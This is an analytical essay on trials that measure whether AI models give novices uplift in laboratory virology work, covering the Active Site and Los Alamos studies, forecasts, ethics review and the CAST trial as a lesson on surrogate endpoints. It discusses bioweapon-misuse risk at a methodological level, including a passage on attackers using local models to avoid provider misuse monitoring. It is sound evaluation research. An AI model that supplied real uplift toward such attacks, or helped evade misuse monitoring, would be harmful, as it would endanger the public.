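The team changed several rules along the way. On the second day, it introduced an easier pass mark for the warm-up, because few participants were reaching the original one and nobody could move on without passing. It lowered the amount of DNA required for an intermediate milestone before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial ended, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little starting material to produce that much. It based the new threshold on what its own staff could achieve. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers.

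The team disclosed these changes and made all of them before unblinding, the point at which analysts learn who was in which group. The changes would be alarming if the team had known which group would benefit. Blinding doesn't guarantee that a new threshold treats both groups equally, since the samples near the cutoff might come mostly from one group, but it prevents anyone from choosing the threshold to favor that group. A lower threshold also made sense because it could move both groups' results further above the floor.

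The changes matter more for the success rates than for the comparison. Whether 5 percent or 2 percent of novices can "produce a virus" depends partly on how much virus counts as success. The new threshold can only have increased the number of successes, so the team's planning assumptions were at least as far off as they appear. As an estimate of what novices can do, the 5 percent figure needs the caveat that the team adjusted the pass mark after seeing how hard the task was. The most informative report would give the results at both thresholds.

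### What the experts expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*): 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

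The forecasters had a reasonable idea of what novices could do with the internet but greatly overestimated what AI would add. Their forecast of 12 percent for the internet group falls within the interval for that group's true rate, which runs from about 3 to 15 percent. Their forecast of 27 percent for the AI group is about twice the top of that group's interval. Written tests may have misled them. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments.

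This casts doubt on studies in which specialists score attack plans. If experts overestimated how much AI would help with a harmless virus, even with the tasks and time limit set out in advance, graders may well misjudge how much it helps with an attack, though they might not err in the same direction. Hong and colleagues report that experts expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it alone.

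The surprise is also the best argument for having run the trial. Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results. He also values the baseline, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do without AI. Without predictions recorded in advance, people could easily have said afterwards that everyone knew novices would struggle.

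### Three explanations

A null result is much more useful if we know what caused it. The three main explanations for this one lead to different expectations about newer models.

The simplest explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, the other senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The records of DNA assembly support this. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group also came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

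Another explanation is poor elicitation, meaning that the models could have helped but the novices didn't know how to get that help. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture may be more useful to a model than a beginner's description of it. That figure is probably a little too high, because it covers only the OpenAI and Google models. The records for Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of use, did not include uploaded files. Participants' total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

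Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and they regard this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and results. This evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate was also imprecise, with an odds ratio interval of 0.71 to 2.73. The amount of use is also a poor measure of its quality, since someone can ask many vague questions.

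The third explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing and can't easily learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work was more useful than reading about it. But the pattern across tasks is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The AI group did relatively well at cell culture, which depends heavily on tacit skill. It gained nothing in DNA assembly, which begins with a problem that a person can solve at a computer.

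Some biosecurity specialists think people rely too much on this third explanation. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor defence. This is informed opinion, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial supports them on cell culture but gives less support elsewhere, since more than four in five people in each group failed at DNA assembly and at virus production.

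The trial's main result is consistent with all three explanations, but how long it stays valid depends on which one is right. If the models gave bad advice, a better model could change the result within months. If the novices were poor at getting useful answers from the models, uplift would grow as people became used to the technology, even with the same models. If the novices lacked tacit skill, better written advice would make little difference, and the null result might hold for years.

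### What the transcripts show

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, published an analysis of what participants had asked the models and what they did next. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* concentrated on DNA assembly. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection of 17 and a suitable way to join them. This is a computational problem, and the analysts expected language models to be good at it.

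In the trial's original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct pieces, but only 12 went on to make the correct products. Many of the 56 had also requested other pieces, so this gap was weaker evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle than it first seemed. The analysts checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces people had used in their final attempt.

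| AI group, DNA assembly | Original records | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Made the correct products | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Another 17 had a workable plan and failed anyway. Gaps in both knowledge and laboratory skill stopped people, although the original records had made skill look like almost the whole problem.

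Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate for laboratory work could be "as high as" 41 percent, because people with the wrong plan might also have made mistakes at the bench. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, which would help explain why they got the plan right. A wrong choice is not always the model's fault, since participants could ignore good advice or leave out information the model needed. But the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that their answers were less reliable when the questions were badly written. The first two explanations are therefore connected, because a novice who asks a poor question gets a worse answer and is less able to notice that it is wrong.

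Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. As a rough calculation, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed DNA assembly, or 32 percent instead of 16. This estimate is optimistic for the reasons above, and most people would still have failed at virus production.

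The prediction is an inference from the quality of a model's answers to the success of the people using it. The trial was meant to test that inference, and forecasters had got it wrong. The prediction is better founded than most benchmark results, because the transcripts show a particular error that stopped particular people, but it is still a prediction. SecureBio also has an interest in the question, because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks whose practical relevance the trial cast doubt on.

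The recount also weakens some of the evidence that AI helped. The trial counted people as having passed a step if they included the right pieces in a longer list. If this leniency helped both groups equally, the comparison may still be fair. But if AI users tended to request more pieces because a model had suggested several possibilities, the scoring rule would explain part of their lead at that step. Instruments measured final outcomes well, but deciding what counted as progress still required human judgment.

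### Limits and proposals for the next trial

Hong and colleagues list several ways the trial differed from a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They did the tasks separately, without having to use the product of one in the next, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual. They could also choose which task to work on, and tasks opened at different times, so the results for single tasks are less reliable than the main comparison. Most of these simplifications made success easier, but they could make AI look either more or less helpful. For example, a model might help find suppliers, or it might recommend the wrong ones.

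Other features probably made AI look less helpful. Participants got four hours of general training, much less than a determined person would get from months of practice, and nobody had built special software around the models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Righetti agrees that a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, and adds that researchers don't yet know whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate real effects. He thinks they may be "first among equals" in a wider body of evidence, a lower status than gold standard.

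Critics of the trial's design have mostly objected to its use of novices. People with some laboratory experience know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model well before complete beginners do. A company that waits for novices to show uplift could therefore get its warning late. Some past attackers were also trained scientists. But novices far outnumber experts, so a small gain among novices could add more risk than a large gain among experts. Together, these arguments support testing both groups. METR's post calls for pilot studies with experts to begin now, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is new research.

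Experts also differ more from one another than novices do, which makes small randomized groups hard to compare. A crossover design, in which each person does one task with the internet alone and a similar task with AI, in random order, would help because it compares two performances by the same person. If those performances have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial needs only a quarter as many people as one with separate groups, though each person does twice the work. It is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing the first doesn't teach people how to do the second. The tasks would also need to be harder than Active Site's. Otherwise, experienced people would succeed with or without AI, and the trial would lose information because scores were too high rather than too low.

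A simpler change would be to let both groups post in forums and write to strangers for advice, as a real attacker could. The groups would still differ only in their access to AI. Training could also cover practical uses of AI, such as photographing cells or unfamiliar equipment. Extra groups could help decide between the three explanations. One might receive a correct written plan, to show how many people fail only because they lack skill. Another might put its questions to the models through an experienced user, to show how much novices are held back by asking poor questions. Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants, because most costs are fixed. But splitting the same 153 people among four groups would leave fewer than 40 in each, so extra groups would need extra people or a task that more participants could complete.

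## The Los Alamos pilot and the ethical limits on realism

Every misuse study has to replace the dangerous parts of an attack with something safe. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research, is a useful example because the team reported its mistakes along with its results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had hands-on biology experience.

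The team randomly assigned five people to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. Participants had to put a supplied piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, grow them, and get them to make proinsulin, the protein the body turns into insulin. An instrument then tested the samples for the protein. The work took three days, and each day's step depended on the one before. Anyone who failed could try once more.

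| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with no uplift. If the same four people would have finished on the first attempt with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about one time in four. The last row is even weaker evidence, because five successes can't split evenly and the ChatGPT group would be ahead half the time by chance. With five people in each group, ChatGPT users would have needed at least four more successes than the control group to reach significance, even in a one-sided test.

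The team also helped people who got stuck. A specialist might suggest how to write another prompt, for example, and would give brief guidance before a second attempt. Four people in the control group needed a second attempt, compared with two in the ChatGPT group, so the help probably did more for the control group and may have hidden some uplift.

In early sessions, the team used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. Volunteers found it distracting and had trouble pointing the camera at the right part of the bench, and some disliked its voice or frequent questions. The model also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but its answers were often long enough to slow people down. If the team had stopped after the first version, it would have measured the interface as much as the model's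 knowledge of biology.

### Advice from the pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task should be, in order of importance, safe, "resolving", representative of a stated threat, divided into segments, and objectively scored. A resolving task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI. Their own task was not resolving, and neither were the tasks in an earlier pilot. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people, in which everyone did surprisingly well and the company saw no sign of uplift.

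Making the task harder helps only if people with AI can still do it, as the floor effect in Active Site's trial showed. A team rarely knows in advance how much a model will help, so it can't easily pick the right difficulty. Splitting the task into segments is a better solution. If someone fails the first segment, the team gives them a correct starting point for the second, so everyone attempts every segment. Active Site, by contrast, let people try virus production only after they had succeeded at cell culture.

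The Los Alamos team also suggests adding obstacles, such as missing ingredients or mislabelled samples, that people without AI would struggle to diagnose. This would make it easier to detect whether AI helps, but might make the task less representative of a real attack. A model that is good at spotting planted errors might not be as good at solving the problems an attacker would meet.

Their advice on statistics is harder to accept. They think people and circumstances vary too much for significance tests to make sense in this field, and they would rather record in detail what people do and where they go wrong. This is probably the right way to find out how AI helps, since they noticed the red-button problem just by watching volunteers in the early sessions. But they also say that regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, and Amazon's safety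 framework has a threshold meant to give one.

They propose a rule of thumb for sample size, which is one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If a very determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. It is unclear why those two percentages should be the same. Even if they are, a study with 100 people has only a 63 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-100 event at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and it would need about 300 people for a 95 percent chance.

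### Six substitutions

When replacing part of an attack makes the work easier for everyone, the success rate rises, but the measured uplift can rise or fall, as with Active Site's simplifications.

| What the study leaves out | Success rate in the study | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material | Probably too high | Unknown |
| A malicious person | Unknown | Unknown |
| Secrecy | Too high | Probably too low if the attacker can use AI privately, otherwise unknown |
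| Buying supplies | Too high | Unknown |
| Months of persistence | Too low | Unknown |
| The final act | Too high, as an estimate of a complete attack | Unknown |

Nobody has run the realistic version of the study to compare, so the effects of using harmless materials are a matter of judgement. Mistakes usually matter less with harmless materials. Active Site chose a virus that can't reproduce by itself and that scientists generally consider simpler to make than influenza. Harder work would leave more room for AI to help, but the model might also give bad advice on it. If a team tests a model with its public safeguards on, a harmless task is also unlikely to trigger refusals, so the study would overstate the help available to an attacker.

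Attackers could be more or less able than the volunteers. Los Alamos employees are an unusual group, even those without laboratory experience, and Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative sample is probably impossible. They recommend recording as much about each participant as privacy rules allow, so that others can at least see who the result describes.

Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, because they can't ask a colleague why an experiment failed. An AI model could partly replace that colleague, so a study of people working openly probably understates the model's value to an attacker. Active Site's trial imitated some of this isolation by blocking email and posting. But an attacker may also fear that the company providing the model is reading the conversation. Anthropic, for example, monitors its platform for signs of misuse. An attacker with this fear would find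 a model running on their own computer more useful, even if it were less capable.

A stocked laboratory removes the need to find suppliers, pass their checks and pay them. Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard kits have made materials less of an obstacle, so this may matter less than it used to. A stocked laboratory also affects the quality of the AI's advice, because participants must use the machines they are given, while an attacker could buy one that the model can advise on well.

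Persistence can change how much difference AI makes. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 5 percent of the time without AI and 10 percent with it, and that people learn nothing from failure. The gap is 5 points after one attempt and 25 points after ten (40 percent against 65), but only 7 after fifty, because nearly everyone has succeeded by then. A short study could therefore understate or overstate what AI adds to months of work, depending on how many attempts an attacker would make. AI might also keep people going when they would otherwise have quit, and a study with fixed sessions would miss that.

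The final act is different because researchers don't replace it with anything. They stop once a participant has made the product or written the plan, and specialists can only guess what would have happened next. Past plotters have often failed at the final stage, so the success rate in a laboratory is not the probability of an attack. A laboratory trial also doesn't test whether AI would help with that stage.

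### Whether paid volunteers try hard enough

An attacker may care enough to spend every evening on a project for a year. Active Site's participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, and Hong and colleagues barred them from studying the subject outside those hours. The participants received an hourly wage and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which could mean succeeding at the tasks or staying to the end. A bonus for success would be closer to an attacker's incentive than an hourly wage, which rewards attendance.

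The group has since advertised larger or clearer incentives. Under its earlier name, Panoplia Laboratories, it advertised a *Molecular Biology Technician* job paying $30 an hour for six weeks in early 2026, plus $1,000 for successfully completing the tasks. Wages would total about $4,500, so the bonus would add a little over a fifth. As Active Site, it advertised a *Research Protocol Technician* job for an eight-week study in summer 2026, paying $26.25 an hour and a bonus of between $230 and $2,400. The top bonus is more than half of the $4,200 or so in wages, though the advertisement doesn't include the criteria for earning it. Active Site then offered the same terms for September to November.

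Participants in the 2025 trial showed little sign of slacking. They attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, and people in the AI group sent about 23 prompts a day. On a standard workload questionnaire, the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. This makes the comparison between them more trustworthy, because unequal effort could have been mistaken for an effect of AI. But these measures don't show that either group tried as hard as an attacker would, since people can attend regularly without spending their own time working out why their cells died.

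How much this matters for uplift is unclear. More determined people might learn to get better answers from the model, or they might find the same information without it. A team could test this by offering a small bonus to half of each group and a large one to the other half. But detecting a change in uplift as big as the uplift itself would take about four times as many people as detecting the uplift alone.

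Ethics also limits how much a study can pay participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that pay should not be coercive or leave people feeling indebted, and that it could attract people who care mainly about the money. A very large bonus might also tempt control participants to use AI secretly, or any participant to skip safety steps.

Coaching, supervision and a stocked laboratory make success more likely. Los Alamos participants had a specialist to help when they got stuck, and Active Site's had safety officers nearby, although the officers did not teach. An attacker would have neither. There is no reason to expect this extra support to roughly offset the effect of participants making too little effort. For example, a determined attacker without equipment and a half-hearted volunteer with all of it could both fail, for reasons that call for different safeguards.

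Longer and freer projects would reduce part of this problem. *Synthetic Biology Associate*, a spring 2026 advertisement for AI and biosecurity research, offered people with laboratory experience 16 weeks of work at 25 hours a week. They would manage their own strategy, time and budget. This is much closer to a real project than a series of set tasks, though participants would still have a salary and legal materials.

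### Who decides what a study may do

Researchers who experiment on people normally need approval from an ethics board, known in the US as an institutional review board. The laboratory's own board reviewed the Los Alamos study, and an outside board reviewed Active Site's. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without federal funding may not legally need this review, but recommend it anyway.

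Boards require informed consent, meaning that participants understand the risks, agree to them and can leave at any time. Hong and colleagues told their volunteers that they could withdraw without penalty or loss of pay for time already spent. This freedom to leave makes it impossible to test what people would do under the pressure a violent group might put on its members.

However, an ethics board mainly protects the participants. Under US federal rules, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. A study that taught a hundred people to make something dangerous could therefore look safe to the board, as long as nobody got hurt during the study. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that boards also try to minimize risks to people outside the study who are likely to be exposed to them. That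 would clearly cover a participant's flatmate, but it is less clear that it would cover the victims of an attack years later.

Biosafety committees review the risk of something escaping from the laboratory. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, from level 1, for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, to level 4, for the most dangerous pathogens. Active Site worked at levels 1 and 2 and kept the materials for each task biologically separate, so that people could not combine them into something hazardous. At level 3 and above, workers need specific training in handling dangerous pathogens before they are allowed in, so a team could not put real novices there.

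Dual-use research policy deals with legitimate work that others could misuse. In the US, it has mostly focused on listed pathogens and experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, such as by helping it spread. It usually wouldn't cover a trial with a harmless virus, even if the trial's purpose is to learn whether people can acquire a worrying skill, so much of the responsibility falls on the researchers.

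Active Site handled this with an advisory board of ten specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. Hong and colleagues consulted the board on the design, and the board assessed the risks of publication before authorizing it. This is a sensible arrangement, but two of the ten members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies had made the models in the trial. An industry representative therefore had a say in whether the public saw the results. The results were published with no sign of interference, but it would be better to let a separate group decide which details are too dangerous to publish, and to commit in advance to publishing the main result whatever it is.

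*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes something similar for AI developers. A developer would leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer, but that is easier than trusting a company to review itself.

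### When measurement adds to the danger

The ethical objection to realism is that a more realistic study would train people in dangerous skills or leave behind a guide to acquiring them. The strength of this objection depends on whether people could learn those skills anyway. Universities teach cell culture and DNA assembly to large numbers of students every year, so teaching 153 more people adds almost nothing to the risk. The objection is much stronger for skills that few people have and no ordinary course teaches.

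Training and publishing also carry different risks. A team can screen the people it trains and knows who they are, but anyone can read a published method, and nobody can withdraw it. Even a result without a method could be harmful, because if a team announced that novices had succeeded with a particular model, attackers would learn which model to use.

But if a developer releases a dangerous model to millions of people because nobody tested it properly, the harm could be far greater than any from a hundred trained volunteers. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasters had overestimated AI's effect in the first trial, so their estimate deserves little weight, but it suggests that a trial with a harmless virus could be informative enough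 to change decisions. If so, the extra information from a dangerous version would have to be very valuable to justify the extra risk.

Some teams avoid the laboratory. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, kept its study of novices entirely digital, partly to limit harm, and acknowledged that others could misuse the findings. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI in that study were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and contrasts this with the small gains in Active Site's laboratory. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But if AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work, the safer, digital design will overstate how much it helps with a whole project.

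Medical researchers can sometimes create the danger they want to study. In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or learn about a disease. They have done this with malaria for decades, because drugs can cure it. In 2021, a team in London infected volunteers aged 18 to 29 with the virus that causes COVID-19. Ethics boards generally expect the question to be important and hard to answer in another way. They also expect the illness to be treatable or usually mild in the people chosen, and the team to stop it from spreading.

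A realistic misuse study would have difficulty meeting those conditions. Volunteers in challenge trials accept a risk to themselves, and doctors can isolate them until they are no longer infectious. In a misuse study, most of the risk falls on strangers who never agreed to it, and researchers can't make participants unlearn a skill or prevent them from passing it on. The comparison with challenge trials therefore doesn't justify training novices to do dangerous work, even if they are willing.

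It does suggest the narrower option of studying people who already have the skills. Scientists authorized to work with dangerous pathogens could do part of their normal work with and without AI, in their usual laboratory, so nobody new would learn how to do it. Such a study would have the realistic materials that Active Site lacked but not the novices it had, since an ethical study probably can't have both.

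Defenders of harmless stand-ins reply that working with them takes the same hand skills as working with dangerous organisms. They argue that someone who can keep one kind of cell alive and free of contamination has learned most of what they need for another. This is plausible for basic techniques, but less so for steps that depend on the particular organism, which may be where attempts usually fail.

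Researchers could test the claim without giving novices anything dangerous. They could train people on one harmless virus and then test them on another that is harder to work with but also harmless. If success on the first strongly predicted success on the second, the case for shared skills would be stronger. They could also give a stand-in task to scientists who are already due to train for high-containment work, and check whether their scores predict how well they do in that training.

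Both checks concern people's ability, but a study of uplift must also check whether the AI's help carries over between tasks. Even if people's skills carried over perfectly from one virus to another, the AI's help might not, because the model could give good advice about a common laboratory virus and poor advice about a rare one. To test this, a team would have to measure uplift on several different kinds of harmless task and see whether the gain on some predicts the gain on the rest. If the gain varied widely even among harmless tasks, there would be little reason to expect the gain on any one of them to match the gain on a dangerous task.

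## The CAST heart-drug trial and surrogate endpoints

A harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one is what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, an outcome they measure because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to observe than the one that matters. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a cancer-prevention trial that might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect a drop in deaths or symptoms, but needed only about a third as many because the researchers looked for cancer in biopsies instead. However, a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

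### Why doctors trusted the heartbeat

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Many patients barely notice them, but Fleming and DeMets report that these beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Many of these deaths happen when the heart's rhythm suddenly fails, so it seemed obvious that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would save lives.

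Other evidence pointed the same way. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist Maloney (1989) explains that frequent extra beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped. A pilot study of about 500 patients had gone well, but it was designed to test whether a larger trial was feasible and could not show whether the drugs were safe. Earlier trials had looked at survival but were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki Journal Club. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs that suppressed extra beats best. Regulators had approved them for serious rhythm problems, but doctors also prescribed them for milder ones.

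Doctors could see on a portable heart monitor that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but they had almost no chance of noticing the harm in their own practices. At the death rates CAST later found, a doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have expected one or two deaths in ten months, compared with about half a death without them.

### The trial and the deaths

CAST began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a plan to enroll 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record. *Preliminary report* (1989) published the first results. Patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour (ten, according to Fleming and DeMets), with mild symptoms or none. Before random assignment, every patient tried the study drugs to see whether one suppressed the extra beats. Of the 2,309 people who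 had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, 1,727 responded. Only those 1,727 went on to the comparison of drug and placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

CAST was an unusually direct test of the surrogate because everyone in the comparison had already shown the improvement that doctors were relying on. The only open question was whether that improvement would keep them alive. The results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months were as follows.

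| | Drug (730 people) | Placebo (725 people) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

An independent safety board reviewed the data in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Once all the records were collected, the count had risen to 63 deaths among patients on the drugs and 26 among those on placebo.

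The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. In the first phase of CAST, everyone had taken a drug, so the investigators had no placebo group to compare early deaths against. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they added one for the second stage. They stopped that stage early too, because there were too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine and they thought a long-term benefit was unlikely.

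CAST's external validity was also uncertain. Its first report warned that nobody knew whether the result applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors nevertheless applied the result to many heart conditions the trial had not covered.

### How a good predictor misleads

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Extra heartbeats may predict death mainly because a badly damaged heart causes both, in which case suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. Maloney notes that drugs of this type can also turn harmless extra beats into a fatal rhythm.

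An invented example shows how both things can be true. Suppose 60 percent of untreated patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and a drug cuts this to 10 percent. The middle column shows the results if the drug affects survival only by suppressing extra beats, and the last column shows the results if it also adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

| | Placebo | Drug works only through the beats | Drug also has its own risk |
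|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths among those patients | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Deaths among everyone else | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Deaths overall | 3.8% | 2.3% | 6.3% |

In every column, people with frequent extra beats die more often than people without them. This is true even in the last column, where the drug has raised the death rate by two-thirds, so a researcher who checked only that correlation would miss the harm.

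The statistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate would need beyond correlation. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In simplified form, his two main conditions are

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The second condition is the correlation: knowing the surrogate must help predict the outcome. The first is much stricter. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had must tell us nothing more about their risk. In the table, the middle column passes, because patients with few extra beats have a 2 percent risk with or without the drug. The last column fails, because their risk is 6 percent with the drug. (Prentice's own version uses the death rate at each moment of follow-up, given the surrogate's history up to then.)

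If the first condition holds, a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the outcome either, because it has no other way to affect the outcome. But *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that a significant effect on the surrogate doesn't guarantee one on the outcome. To make that inference, Prentice also had to assume that changes in the surrogate don't cancel out in their effect on average risk.

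Prentice's criterion is relevant to AI because it supports the inference a developer most wants to make, that if an AI gives no uplift on a test, it will give none in an attack. But this inference assumes that the AI can help an attacker only through what the test measures, and nobody has shown that for any test.

Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criterion is also hard to verify. A researcher has to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once the surrogate is taken into account, and like any equivalence test, this requires a very large sample. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trials that use surrogates, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

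Prentice also insisted that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. The number of cigarettes people smoke afterwards is a reasonable surrogate for comparing two educational programmes against lung cancer, but it is useless for testing a pill that prevents lung cancer in smokers.

### Four kinds of failure and a partial success

Fleming and DeMets sort failed surrogates into four kinds. The AI counterparts in the last column are hypothetical.

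| What goes wrong | In medicine | A possible counterpart with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate marks the risk but doesn't cause it | Extra beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart | Trained people do well on biology tests and in the laboratory, but AI raises the score without supplying the training |
| The treatment fixes one cause and leaves others | A drug corrects the rhythm, but the heart still fails | AI improves the written plan, but the person can't carry it out |
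| The treatment works by a route the surrogate misses | Beta blockers prolong survival, apparently without doing so by suppressing extra beats | AI helps someone stay hidden or keep going, which a biology test can't detect |
| The treatment has separate effects of its own | Some cholesterol treatments went with more deaths from other causes | AI gives a confident wrong answer, and the person wastes months on it |

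Beta blockers, which Maloney mentions in passing, save lives, but someone who judged them only by their effect on extra heartbeats could have dismissed them. A safety team could make a similar mistake by dismissing a model's risk because a test showed no uplift, when the model helps with something the test didn't measure.

Cholesterol illustrates why Prentice tied surrogates to particular treatments, since lowering it went with lower overall mortality for one drug but not for a mix of other treatments. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and overall mortality rose by 1 percent. Then a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total mortality by 30 percent.

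Blood pressure has been a more reliable surrogate. One large study found 17 percent fewer deaths among people with mildly high blood pressure on a treatment programme that began with diuretics, drugs that make the body shed salt and water. A later trial of low doses in older people confirmed the benefits for survival, strokes and nonfatal heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets therefore accept blood pressure as an apparently reliable surrogate when testing low-dose diuretics. They would not assume the same for a new type of drug, which might lower blood pressure equally well but do harm in another way.

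Researchers could trust blood pressure in this case because they had measured it and the outcomes that matter in the same trials. Statisticians have since extended this idea by comparing treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the true outcome across many trials. If trials with a larger effect on the surrogate consistently have a larger effect on the outcome, the surrogate can help predict how a similar new treatment will affect the outcome. This correlation across trials can be weak even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated across patients, as in the invented example above.

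### From a test answer to an attack

Studies of AI misuse measure different points on the way to an attack.

| Stage | What researchers can observe | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers | Whether a model, or a person using it, answers correctly | Whether they could turn the answers into a plan |
| Written plans | How workable graders think the plan is | Whether the plan would survive contact with a laboratory |
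| Laboratory tasks | Whether instruments confirm the result | Whether the person could combine the tasks and find their own supplies |
| A complete project | Whether someone can get from an idea to a harmless product on their own | Whether they could do it in secret with dangerous material, and then use it |
| An attack | Nothing that a study could ethically arrange | |

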